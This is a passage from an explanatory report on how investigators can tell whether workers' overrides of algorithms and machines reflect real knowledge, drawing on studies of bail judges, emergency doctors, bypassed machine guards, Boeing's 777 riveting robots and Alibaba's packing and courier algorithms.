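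They estimated the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges, since the rota assigned cases to judges almost at random. For each cut-off in the risk score, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone below that cut-off.

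The estimate depended heavily on the method. If the researchers had only considered the two extremes, that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that all of them would have, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. With the extended lines, they estimated it at 90%. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure is less certain.

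The estimated misconduct rate if judges had released everybody was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people they did release. Taken at face value, this means the defendants they jailed were on average less risky than those they released.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones with confidence, but luck does not explain the differences between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so disciplining judges for high override rates would not have targeted the bad ones.

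The better judges seem to have differed from the worse ones in how well they used information that the algorithm did not use. Judges received a report on each defendant that included details such as mental illness, homelessness and an out-of-state address. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, which suggests that they drew on useful information outside those data. The worse judges did less well than their model, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

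The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

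These judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it easier to say that an override was wrong. The result also changed little when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their social cost. But the result comes from one algorithm in one city, and other research is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk, while Ben-Michael and others found that a widely used algorithm made more errors than judges did on their own.

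The bail and hiring results are compatible with the child-welfare result, partly because the researchers asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers were more likely to override a score when it was wrong. Workers can do this and still make more errors than the system if most of its scores are right. The workers also had different information. The hotline staff had listened to the caller and could search the records, while the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes.

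### A test for information that the algorithm lacks

A worker can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something that it does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. If an expert adds nothing to the recorded data, then among cases with identical data, her decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes. The test checks whether they are:

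1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are the same or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. Find how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert was probably using information outside the recorded data.

They tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine facts was available for comparison. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

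By this measure, the doctors were right only 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, including nearly all who needed admission and many who did not. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time while missing hardly any more serious cases than the doctors did. A cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but would have missed about a quarter of the serious cases.

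Yet the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the two decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. Fewer than one in 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well as the doctors. Alur and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked about things the score leaves out, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

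An investigator could apply the same test to overrides by pairing cases that look identical to the system, where the worker overrode one and accepted the other. The test needs many such pairs, which are hard to find when a system uses hundreds of inputs. It also needs outcomes for both decisions. The hospital data came close to providing them, because a different specialist decided on urgent treatment and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. The test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. If a nurse overrides a dose and prevents a bad reaction, the override would appear wrong because the reaction never happened.

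### How much the worker and the AI both know

The value of combining a worker with an AI system depends on how far their information overlaps. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat what each side knows as a collection of separate cues and define an overlap coefficient:

λ = number of the AI's cues that the human already has ÷ number of cues the AI has

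In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has given a verdict and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using entirely separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. If they used the same evidence, it stays at 6.5%.

In the model, people double-count the cues they share with the AI, as the radiologists in the earlier study did. When overlap is low, advice helps them anyway. With moderate overlap, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better.

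λ can mislead an investigator studying overrides, because it measures how much the AI adds to the human, not how much the human adds to the AI. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 cues and a worker has 40, all of which the AI also has. Then λ is only 4%, yet the worker knows nothing that could justify an override. The share of the worker's cues that the AI lacks is more useful, and here it is zero.

That share can change. Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, unless the systems gain access to new kinds of data. A new sensor could therefore make a worker's knowledge redundant. Workers may also stop looking for information themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang's *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that AI advice can lead even a rational person to skip an inquiry that would have improved the final decision.

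### The pattern of an informed override

An informed override relies on a relevant fact that the system lacked or misread. Warehouse packers, for instance, may have information about an item that the packing algorithm lacks. Informed overrides should be concentrated in cases where such a fact is present, and those cases should turn out differently from others that the system treats as the same.

An operator might override a maintenance schedule because she hears a bearing grinding. An engineer could inspect the bearings she flagged along with a random sample of those she left running, matched for age and hours of use. If she is well informed, the flagged bearings will be more worn. She should also be able to say, before anyone opens the machine, what she heard, since a reason given afterwards may be a guess that fits the result.

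If she instead overrides the schedule more often after a breakdown elsewhere in the plant, and the bearings she flags are no more worn than the rest, she is behaving more like the weaker bail judges. The same is true if her stated reason is the machine's age, which the schedule already takes into account.

If the inspection supports her, the engineer can fit a sensor that picks up the grinding and feed its readings into the schedule. Her overrides because of grinding should then become rare. If they continue, either the sensor is missing part of what she hears or she is responding to something else, and it would be worth asking her which.

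## Machine guards that workers bypass

An investigator can sometimes tell that a worker's refusal to use a system points to a fault in the system, even without knowing the outcome. If the worker could not have done the job without bypassing the system, the system does not fit the job. Safety engineers use a formal procedure based on this idea to judge whether a machine gives people a reason to bypass its guards.

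### What guards and interlocks do

A guard is a barrier that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous parts. Some guards are fixed, such as a fence bolted to the floor, and others open like a door. Some safeguards have no barrier. A light curtain, for example, stops the machine when someone reaches through its beams.

Designers add interlocks to guard doors because an open door doesn't protect workers from a running machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for these devices, defines an interlock as a device that prevents dangerous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is not closed. If someone opens the door while the machine is running, the control system stops the machine.

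An interlock is automation with one goal, and the only information it uses is the position of the door. That is enough during ordinary production, when nobody needs to be inside. But a worker setting up a cutting machine may have to watch the tool approach the metal from close by, and one looking for a fault may have to see the sticking part move. The interlock stops the machine for both of them, as its designers intended. The factory's goal of keeping people away from moving parts then conflicts with a task that someone has to do beside them.

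The standard calls bypassing "defeating" and includes any method people could foreseeably use, whether by hand or with objects such as coins, tape, wire or a spare key. One common method is to take the metal tongue off the door and leave it in the switch, so that the door always registers as closed. The tongue, like the patient's barcode taped to a door frame, gives the system the input it requires.

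### How often workers bypass guards

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate the scale of the problem in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, a study for Germany's workplace accident insurers (whose umbrella body is now called DGUV). They collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from safety inspectors and companies' safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of the safeguards on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. The companies' own specialists estimated just under a third.

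A DGUV press release gave the result as at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines, which is different from the share of guards bypassed. If ten machines have three guards each, and workers bypass one guard on four of the machines, they have bypassed 13% of the guards but affected 40% of the machines.

Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, which gave details of 202 machines. Of these, 58% dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. Bypassing a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. In 19 cases the manufacturer's fitters had shown people how to do it, and in ten the machine had come with the means, such as a key or a code.

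Around 30–40% of the machines that workers had bypassed for setup or automatic running offered no safe way to do the work without a bypass, which is the study's best evidence that the machines themselves were often at fault. Most did offer a safe way, though it may have been slower or given a worse view. About a quarter of operators said the bypass made the work faster and more productive, while just over 9% said the process required it. The researchers did not examine machines with intact guards, so the study does not show whether those machines were better designed.

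DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a second survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The estimate was 39.6% in wood and metal firms and 22.4% in the chemical industry.

When respondents named the tasks for which people most often bypassed safeguards, 63.3% chose finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setup and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. In all three, a worker often needs to see the machine move or control its movement precisely. Respondents also reported that people bypassed movable guards far more than devices such as light curtains, which get in the way less. Both results suggest that bypassing depends on how much a safeguard obstructs the task.

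These surveys mostly record what safety experts believe. Nobody inspected a random sample of machines, and the second survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the subject. Its 27.2% figure is also an average of respondents' percentages, so a workshop with five machines may count for as much as a plant with 500.

The 37% figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the 27.2% figure is a share of machines in many industries, so the difference between them does not show that bypassing has declined. In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents said that people bypassed fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 18.5% said more. These answers are some evidence of improvement, but they are again only opinion.

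### How to assess the incentive

DGUV's research institute developed a way to assess a machine before or after anyone bypasses it, and standard-setters adopted it in EN ISO 14119, the European version of the ISO standard. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), a short guide to the method, says that someone familiar with operating the machine should supply the answers. The assessor takes each safeguard separately:

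1. List the tasks people do on the machine, from first start-up to clearing faults, and its operating modes, such as automatic running, setup and service.
2. For each task, ask whether the machine's design permits it in the mode that people use.
3. Ask whether people can do the task without bypassing the safeguard.
4. If both answers are yes, imagine that the safeguard is not there and rate each advantage to the worker as none (0), slight (+) or clear (++).
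5. Rate the incentive as low if there are no advantages, present if there is at least one, and high if the answer to either question was no.

Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, reproduces the standard's table for rating workers' incentive to bypass a guard. The table lists eleven possible advantages of bypassing, including speed, precision, a better view, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. Even if a worker would gain all eleven, the incentive is rated only as "present". The rating is "high" only for tasks that the machine doesn't allow people to do properly.

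### A jam on a conveyor

Suppose a conveyor carries bags of soil through an enclosure, and opening the door stops the belt. Under the instructions, workers clean the conveyor and clear jams in service mode, with the door open and the belt still. But when a bag gets stuck under a roller, workers can free it only by pulling on it while the belt moves back a few centimetres.

| Task | Mode | Permitted in this mode? | Possible without a bypass? | Advantages of a bypass | Incentive |
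|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Automatic | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Weekly cleaning | Service | Yes | Yes | Faster (+), less effort (+) | Present |
| Freeing a stuck bag | Service | Yes | No | Not rated | High |

The interlock's overall rating is high because the method uses the worst rating for any task. The DGUV guide forbids averaging, since a worker who bypasses a guard for one rare task may not restore it afterwards. In the 2006 study, people who had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases. A worker who bypasses the interlock to clear a monthly jam could therefore leave the conveyor unguarded until the next one.

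An engineer could add a mode for clearing jams, in which the belt creeps backwards with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a button. DGUV's *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* describes such controls, which stop the dangerous movement as soon as the worker lets go. With this mode, the answer to the third question would be yes. The incentive might still be "present", because a worker could free the bag faster with the belt at full speed. The engineer would therefore have to check whether the button was easy to reach and the creeping speed was tolerable.

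### When the machine is unsafe whatever the other ratings

DGUV's *A new app* (2018) states that a machine is not safe if the answer to either yes-or-no question is no, however the assessor ranks the advantages. In the conveyor example, production stops unless someone frees the bag, which they cannot do with the interlock working. Training them to respect the interlock would not change that. The 2011 guide says that a machine with a high rating fails the basic European safety requirements and should not carry the CE mark.

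A bypass that the task requires is evidence of misaligned automation, even if only one worker ever did it and that worker dislikes machines. The override studies could establish misalignment only with large samples and careful statistics. But the misalignment may come from how the employer uses the machine. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) holds the manufacturer responsible for a missing setup mode, but also notes that machines can become more prone to faults when companies run them outside their specification. If the maker designed the conveyor for boxes, the buyer may have caused the jams by running other items on it.

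The rule also doesn't show whether the bypass was safe. In the 2006 study, inspectors rated the danger from the bypasses at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators of the same machines rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators come to see a bypass as harmless because it usually causes no accident. So operators can be right that the guard makes their task impossible and still badly underestimate the risk of working without it.

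According to the 2011 guide, if a safeguard has a low rating because bypassing it offers no advantage, and people bypass it anyway, the cause is not poor machine design. This is reasonable as long as the list of tasks is complete. The conveyor would have seemed much better designed if the assessor had never heard about the stuck bags, so an unexplained bypass is a good reason to ask the operators which tasks are missing from the list.

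The middle rating is less conclusive. It identifies tasks where bypassing a guard would help, but whether workers do it also depends on how frustrated they are and what the company tolerates. The guide says the method alone cannot predict whether they will.

### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO published a new edition of the standard in 2024, and Europe adopted it as EN ISO 14119:2025. Most of the main changes that ISO lists deal with test procedures and with systems in which a worker must remove a key from one lock to open another, and none concerns the incentive assessment. That assessment is now in Annex G, which offers guidance rather than requirements. The rules on designing machines to reduce the motivation to bypass guards moved from clause 7 to clause 8.

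IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, reports one relevant addition. When deciding where to mount switches and locks, designers should consider how people might foreseeably defeat them. An amendment in June 2026 made only editorial changes.

European law may matter more than the new edition. According to IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards*, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires guards to allow essential maintenance and tool changes, if possible without being removed. Manufacturers who learn that people regularly bypass their safeguards must also analyse why, and change the product or take other measures if necessary.

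### A version with 72 incentives

The table in ISO 14119 covers what a worker gains by bypassing a guard, but omits habit, ignorance of the danger and pressure from managers. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020) tested a broader tool in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards on Industrial Machines*. The tool lists 72 incentives under ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or safeguard, and corporate climate. Five safety practitioners at four companies in Canada used it on 18 machines and 37 activities.

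The practitioner first records whether people already bypass the safeguard, then rates each incentive as 0, + or ++. A spreadsheet calculates the probability of bypassing:

| Probability | Do people already bypass it? | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half of those present are ++ |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half of those present are ++ |
| Moderate | No | At least one is + or ++ |
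| Low | No | None |

The most common incentives for actual bypasses were making the work easier (18 cases) and having to remove the safeguard to do the task (17 cases). Habit and lack of management commitment were incentives in 11 cases each.

All four companies said the resulting probabilities were accurate for their workplace. Their agreement is weak support, because the tool can give one of the top two ratings only when the practitioner has already reported a bypass. The formula can also lower the probability when a worker gains another reason to bypass the guard. If two of four incentives are rated ++, the probability is "high", but adding a fifth, slight incentive lowers it to "significant".

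The broader tool also omits the standard's rule that a task people cannot do without defeating the safeguard is enough for the worst rating. At a pulp and paper company, the practitioner recorded that people had to remove the safeguard for all eight activities, and the tool rated each one "significant". The tool's longer list is probably more useful for finding out why people bypass a guard than for deciding whether the machine is acceptable.

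One of the companies, in horticulture and agriculture, had a discharge conveyor inside an enclosure with a key-operated interlock. The practitioner found 45 incentives to bypass the interlock when clearing jams, and the tool rated the probability of bypassing as high. Necessity was not among the 45 incentives, so the motive for this bypass may have been speed and convenience, unlike in the invented example.

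Haghighi and colleagues recommend including operators in the assessment, because safety practitioners don't run the machines. The researchers did not test whether using the tool reduced bypassing.

### Managers who tolerate bypassing

A rival explanation is that workers bypass guards because managers let them. In the survey of 2020 to 2022, respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated bypassing, compared with 22.9% where they did not. Reports of accidents from bypassing were about twice as common in the tolerant companies (36.8% against 17.9%). EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, quotes Stefan Otto, who wrote up the survey, as saying that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

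After a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier had been removed, a German court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the removal, according to DGUV's 2021 guidance.

The survey does not show how much of the difference is due to tolerance. Its question was whether a superior had known about a bypass, and a manager may know about one and put up with it because the machine can't run otherwise. Company size may also explain part of the difference. Small firms were more likely to have managers who knew, but they were also much less likely to consider bypassing when buying machines (34% against 65.2% of large firms), so they may have bought machines that were designed worse.

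Even if tolerance caused the whole difference, ending it would lower the tolerant companies' bypass rate only to 22.9%, removing about three in ten of their bypasses. The rest would need another explanation, and poor design is an obvious candidate.

Tolerating bypasses can also preserve a bad design. The 2021 guidance describes a vicious circle in which nobody has an accident, managers accept the bypass, the manufacturer hears no complaint, and the next machine has the same flaw. This resembles the nurses' habit of fixing problems without reporting them. The guidance tells employers to restore the safeguard at once, then discuss the causes with the people involved without assigning blame.

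Comparing tasks on one machine can help separate the two explanations, because the managers stay the same. On the Canadian discharge conveyor, people bypassed the interlock to clear jams but not for weekly cleaning or preventive maintenance. The practitioner recorded a lack of management commitment for all three tasks, so that alone cannot explain the difference. An investigator would learn more about the cause by watching someone clear a jam.

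## Factory robots and warehouse algorithms that workers replaced or corrected

Assessors of machine guards check whether people can do a task without getting round the machine. A similar check applies to robots and algorithms that do or direct the main work, such as riveting an aircraft or choosing a box for an order. When the automated plan doesn't work, someone has to finish the job another way, and what that person does can help an investigator find where the automation doesn't suit the work. The parts may vary more than the machine can handle, the algorithm may lack information, or its goal may leave out the effort of carrying out its instructions.

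### How Boeing's robots riveted the 777

For about two decades, mechanics at Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, joined the fuselage panels of the 777 airliner by hand while large fixed frames held the panels in place. The work was repetitive and strenuous, and Boeing said it caused more than half of all employee injuries on the 777 programme (Buxbaum, *Robots joining Boeing workforce*). In 2015, Boeing brought in robots to drill holes and install about 50,000 fasteners that mechanics had installed by hand (Boeing, *777 Quality Information*).

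Gates, in *Boeing’s struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl*, a Seattle Times report from 2016, describes the new process:

1. Suppliers drill extra holes in the panels, frames and floor beams, so that the pieces line up with each other and need no fixed frame.
2. Mechanics lever 14 large panels onto a cradle, line up the holes and tack the panels together with temporary fasteners.
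3. The cradle rolls to a cell with four robots. One pair works on the upper half of the section and the other on the lower half. In each pair, one robot is outside the skin and the other inside. The outside robot inserts a rivet while the inside robot flattens its other end.
4. The section rolls on, and mechanics install the other fasteners by hand, including those in cramped places such as the space under the flight deck.

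Boeing used the robots on the heaviest joints, where large rivets go through thick metal. It wanted them to do the hardest 20% of the fastening.

### Panels that were never in quite the same place

At first the panels did not fit together well. Positioning them could put production up to two days behind schedule, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing’s automated 777 production system is back on track* (2017). If a panel was crooked, a robot might drill in the wrong place.

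Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president in charge of the 777, told The Daily Herald that his team learned early on how much the old method relied on mechanics adjusting as they went. The mechanics had not drilled every rivet hole in exactly the same spot or loaded every panel in exactly the same position, but they were close enough to do the job. "Automation can't adjust" the way a person can, Clark said. The mechanics had been correcting for this variation for years, so it's not surprising that the planners underestimated it.

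The robots put several hundred rivets into a sharply curved part of one fuselage before engineers saw that the work was not precise enough, and all of them had to come out. In some areas the robots struggled to drive rivets at all, so designers switched to a threaded pin. After a small software change, someone ran the robots without first checking the new code in a simulation, and the robots scored a skin panel so badly that Boeing had to replace it. Some people who were there for the start-up said that workers crashed a robot into an aircraft almost every week. Clark called that an exaggeration but acknowledged that there had been mishaps.

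Johnsson and Shukovsky (2019) add in *Boeing Sends In the Humans After Robots Botch 777 Jet Assembly* that Boeing struggled to keep the inside and outside robots in sync. This problem is separate from panels being out of place, although each could worsen the other.

### What the mechanics reported in 2016

The mechanics Gates interviewed worked further down the line, in final assembly. They did not operate the robots and could not switch them off. Boeing's policy was to keep the line moving even when work was unfinished, so aircraft moved on with jobs still to be done, sometimes out onto the airfield. Final-assembly mechanics kept deliveries on schedule by working long overtime, with two days off a month.

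One mechanic called the system "a horrible failure", and another employee said each section arrived with hundreds of incomplete jobs. Some fuselages had so many temporary fasteners sticking out that mechanics compared them to porcupines. The workers spoke anonymously because they feared retribution.

Clark disputed their explanation. The robots had built only 20 sections, and only every other aircraft contained one. He said the bigger problem was suppliers, including a company whose workers had been on strike for nearly six weeks. He also said running the robots slowly during testing left jobs unfinished even when nothing was defective. Some of the unfinished work, he said, was manual work in the new building, which mechanics there found slow and difficult.

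Later events partly support Clark. In 2024, years after Boeing had taken the robots off two of the three fuselage sections, West Hawaii Today's *As strike looms, Boeing pushes 777 jets through chaotic production* reported tens of thousands of unfinished jobs on each 777, which workers attributed to defects and parts shortages. So the factory could leave a lot of work unfinished even without those robots. But Clark conceded that the new system had added to the backlog in 2016. The mechanics could easily see that work was arriving unfinished, but it was harder for them to tell how much of it came from the robots.

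Only every other aircraft had a robot-built section, so Boeing could have settled much of this argument by comparing the number of unfinished jobs on those aircraft with the number on the others. Both groups passed through the same factory in the same months, with the same shortages. Gates reports no such comparison from either side.

A few months later, the company did give The Daily Herald a different figure, saying it had made about a tenth as many repairs after accidents in the robots' building as on the traditional line. This is some evidence that collisions were not the main problem. But it covers only accidents, so it leaves out unfinished jobs and possibly the rivets that engineers removed for being imprecise. The newspaper also doesn't say whether the figure accounts for how few sections the new building was making.

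### What replaced the robots

In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft fuselage sections with flex tracks. Mechanics attach flexible tracks to the outside of the fuselage, and computer-controlled drills ride along them. The mechanics then install the fasteners by hand. A Boeing spokesman told Johnsson and Shukovsky that flex tracks were more reliable than the robots and needed less manual work and less rework.

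The journalists Johnsson and Shukovsky write that Boeing was "dumping" one of its most ambitious attempts at automation and relying on skilled mechanics. Boeing disputes that it discontinued the system. It still lines up panels by their pre-drilled holes, machines still drill the fuselage, and robots still work on the middle section and on the wings of the newer 777X.

Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Boeing abandoned the paired robots for two sections but kept automating the task by other means. The machine still does the drilling, which is among the most physically demanding parts of the job, so it would be wrong to conclude that humans beat robots.

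In both places where automation lasted, a person did the job that had required a second robot to match the first. On the middle section, Gates reports, Boeing used only an outside robot, and mechanics followed its work from the inside, fitting collars onto the fasteners. That section needed no one-piece rivets, so no second robot had to flatten them. Flex tracks divide the work similarly, as a machine drills from outside and a person fastens from inside. The middle section also differs in shape and in its fasteners, so this doesn't prove that synchronisation was the decisive fault, but it fits the press account well.

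### The three years in between

Almost three years passed between the mechanics' complaints in the Seattle Times and the switch to flex tracks. Neither Boeing's account nor the press reports include a cost estimate for that period. The known consequences include the overtime, the removed rivets, the replaced panel and the delays. Clark told Johnsson and Shukovsky that the project "took years off my life".

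Some of this was probably avoidable, because the replacement already existed. A Boeing photograph shows a flex track joining 777 fuselage sections in final assembly in May 2012, three years before the robots arrived. But Boeing had redesigned parts of the fuselage to use easier fasteners before the switch, and some of that redesign began because the robots could not drive rivets. Clark said the company had learned how to design for automation from using the robots. Switching earlier would have saved some overtime, but Boeing might have missed some of those lessons.

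The complaints of 2016 also didn't prove that the robots would fail, because a new system with temporary problems and a system that doesn't suit the work can look the same in the first year. In January 2017 the robots were starting to drill on time, and Boeing expected to make all three sections with the new process within months. The schedule was a better test than the complaints. Boeing had earlier hoped to be making all three sections by that January, and an investigator could have recorded the new dates and checked whether the company met them.

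### Packers who took a bigger box

At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers could easily override it by reaching for a bigger box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

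Sun and colleagues divide these departures into two kinds. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, explain the distinction by whether workers could have packed as instructed. Sometimes the algorithm lacked information and its instruction was impossible to follow. At other times workers could have followed the instruction but rejected it because it took more effort.

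Software at the online supermarket Picnic could give workers impossible packing instructions. *A Two-Stage 3D Bin Packing Algorithm* (Goslinga, 2022) explains that the software packed groceries by volume and filled each container to at most 85%. Suppose a container measures 40 by 30 by 20 cm, and a customer orders a roll of wrapping paper 60 cm long and 5 cm thick. The roll takes up about 1.2 of the container's 24 litres, so there is plenty of room by volume. But the longest straight line inside the container is about 54 cm, so the roll won't fit at any angle. A worker who puts it elsewhere is making an informed override based on the roll's length, which the software didn't take into account.

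Complexity deviations are harder to judge. The packing algorithms were designed to minimise the surface area of the box, according to a profile of Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, in WashU's *Washington People*. The algorithms' solutions sometimes frustrated workers by requiring them to turn items in complicated ways.

Whether the worker or the algorithm is right depends on costs that the algorithm leaves out. Suppose the smaller box saves 2 cents of cardboard, and a packer costs the company $6 an hour, or a sixth of a cent per second. The smaller box then saves money only if it takes less than 12 seconds longer to pack. If it takes 20 seconds longer, the extra labor costs 3.3 cents, so a worker who takes the bigger box saves the company money.

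An investigator could separate the two kinds of deviation by giving some of the rejected orders to a second packer, with the prescribed box and no time limit. If the second packer can't fit the items in, the algorithm lacks relevant information. If the items do fit, the time it took shows whether the smaller box was worth the effort. A few cases would stay unclear, since a patient expert may be able to fit items that a tired novice can't.

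### An algorithm that expects disagreement

Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to allow for what packers would do:

1. The original algorithm chooses a box.
2. A machine-learning model predicts whether a worker is likely to switch to a larger one.
3. If so, the new algorithm adjusts the instruction in advance, and the order counts as a "targeted package".

The adjustment saves time by improving the first instruction. A packer who discovers halfway through that the items won't fit has to start again with another box, and loses time even when switching is the right decision.

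The researchers tested this at Alibaba by randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. The test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018, according to a university summary of the same paper (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). On targeted packages, the new algorithm lowered the rate at which workers switched to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

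The control group's 29.5% was about five times the overall deviation rate, so the model could identify in advance the orders for which packers would reject the recommended box. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the orders and not from a few stubborn workers. The drop to 23.8% also suggests this, because a packer who simply disliked taking instructions from a machine would have had no reason to switch boxes less often when the machine recommended a different one.

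Another warehouse experiment with Alibaba gives further reason to doubt that workers generally dislike algorithms. UCLA Anderson Review reports that productivity was 17.9% higher among workers who believed an algorithm had set their workload than among those who believed a manager had. The experiment included only 50 workers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Most of the switching continued after the redesign, however. Of every 1,000 targeted packages, packers moved about 295 to a larger box under the old algorithm and 238 under the new one. Under the old algorithm, the other 705 went into the prescribed box, or at least not into a larger one. If the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for all 1,000, many customers received more cardboard than their orders needed.

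This makes the financial benefit harder to estimate. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year and says that box costs may rise, but that faster packing more than offsets this. WashU's *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* puts the saving at more than $3 million and says that material costs fall. Both announcements came before the paper's final revision, so the measured changes in switching and packing time are more reliable than these financial claims.

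The redesign also predicts disagreement, but not whether it is justified. It would accommodate a packer's habit of taking big boxes in much the same way as a packer's knowledge that a parcel is fragile. This may not matter for the saving in packing time, but it matters to an investigator, since a fall in deviations could mean either that the algorithm has improved or that its instructions now match what packers would do anyway.

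### Couriers who went to the nearest stop

The evidence from delivery couriers is less certain. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops, drawn from six months of Shanghai records published by Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm. They trained a model to predict travel times, then used it to calculate the fastest order of stops for each route (the travelling salesman problem). After each delivery, they compared the courier's next stop with the calculated one and recalculated the order if the courier had gone elsewhere.

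Couriers chose the calculated stop 47% of the time. Agreement fell from 65% with two packages left to below 30% with 14 or more. When couriers chose a different stop, they tended to go somewhere close by. The researchers estimated that a courier would usually prefer an alternative once the calculated stop was more than about 37% further away in both distance and time. The preference for nearby stops was stronger in the evening rush hour.

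The couriers' routes had a median predicted time 54% longer than that of the calculated route, and only about 6% of them were at least as fast. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that couriers put immediate gains ahead of the efficiency of the whole route.

But these were not necessarily refusals, because the couriers may never have seen the "recommended" route and may just have planned badly. The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated that route themselves afterwards. Earlier research by Li and Phillips, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite, is clearer evidence that couriers reject advice, since 75% of the deliveries in it departed from a prescribed order.

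The 54% may also be too high. Couriers took a median of 51% longer to complete their routes than the model predicted. The researchers take this as a sign that couriers did not have better information about traffic. It also shows that the model left out a good deal of time, especially on short hops, where parking and finding the customer probably take more time than driving. Suppose the model predicts 100 minutes for the calculated route and 154 for the courier's, and both actually take 50 minutes longer than predicted. The courier's route then takes 204 minutes and the calculated route 150, a difference of 36%.

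The records also omit what couriers know about customers. A courier may go to an office before it closes, or avoid a street when children are leaving school, and either choice could look short-sighted when judged only by travel time. But local knowledge doesn't obviously explain a consistent preference for the nearest stop, which persisted when the researchers calculated the shortest distance instead of the shortest time. If couriers' detours improved with experience, more experienced couriers should also have lost less time by the model's measure. Their median loss was 54%, against 55% for the rest, though the comparison is weak because "experienced" meant having worked more than 11 days.

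Route length made more difference. The median loss was 29% on the shorter routes and 80% on the longer ones. People can find a good order for four stops by looking at a map, but not for 19, so one would expect this pattern if couriers were working out the routes themselves. It is little evidence of whether they would refuse a good route if shown one.

### Telling the misfits apart

The table leaves out the couriers, since it is unclear whether they refused anything.

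| Misfit | Example | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical variation | 777 panels that were not in exactly the same position | Whether errors increase as parts sit further from their planned position |
| Missing information | Groceries that fit by volume but not by length | Whether anyone can carry out the instruction |
| A goal that ignores effort | Boxes that save cardboard but are awkward to pack | Whether the extra work costs more than the instruction saves |

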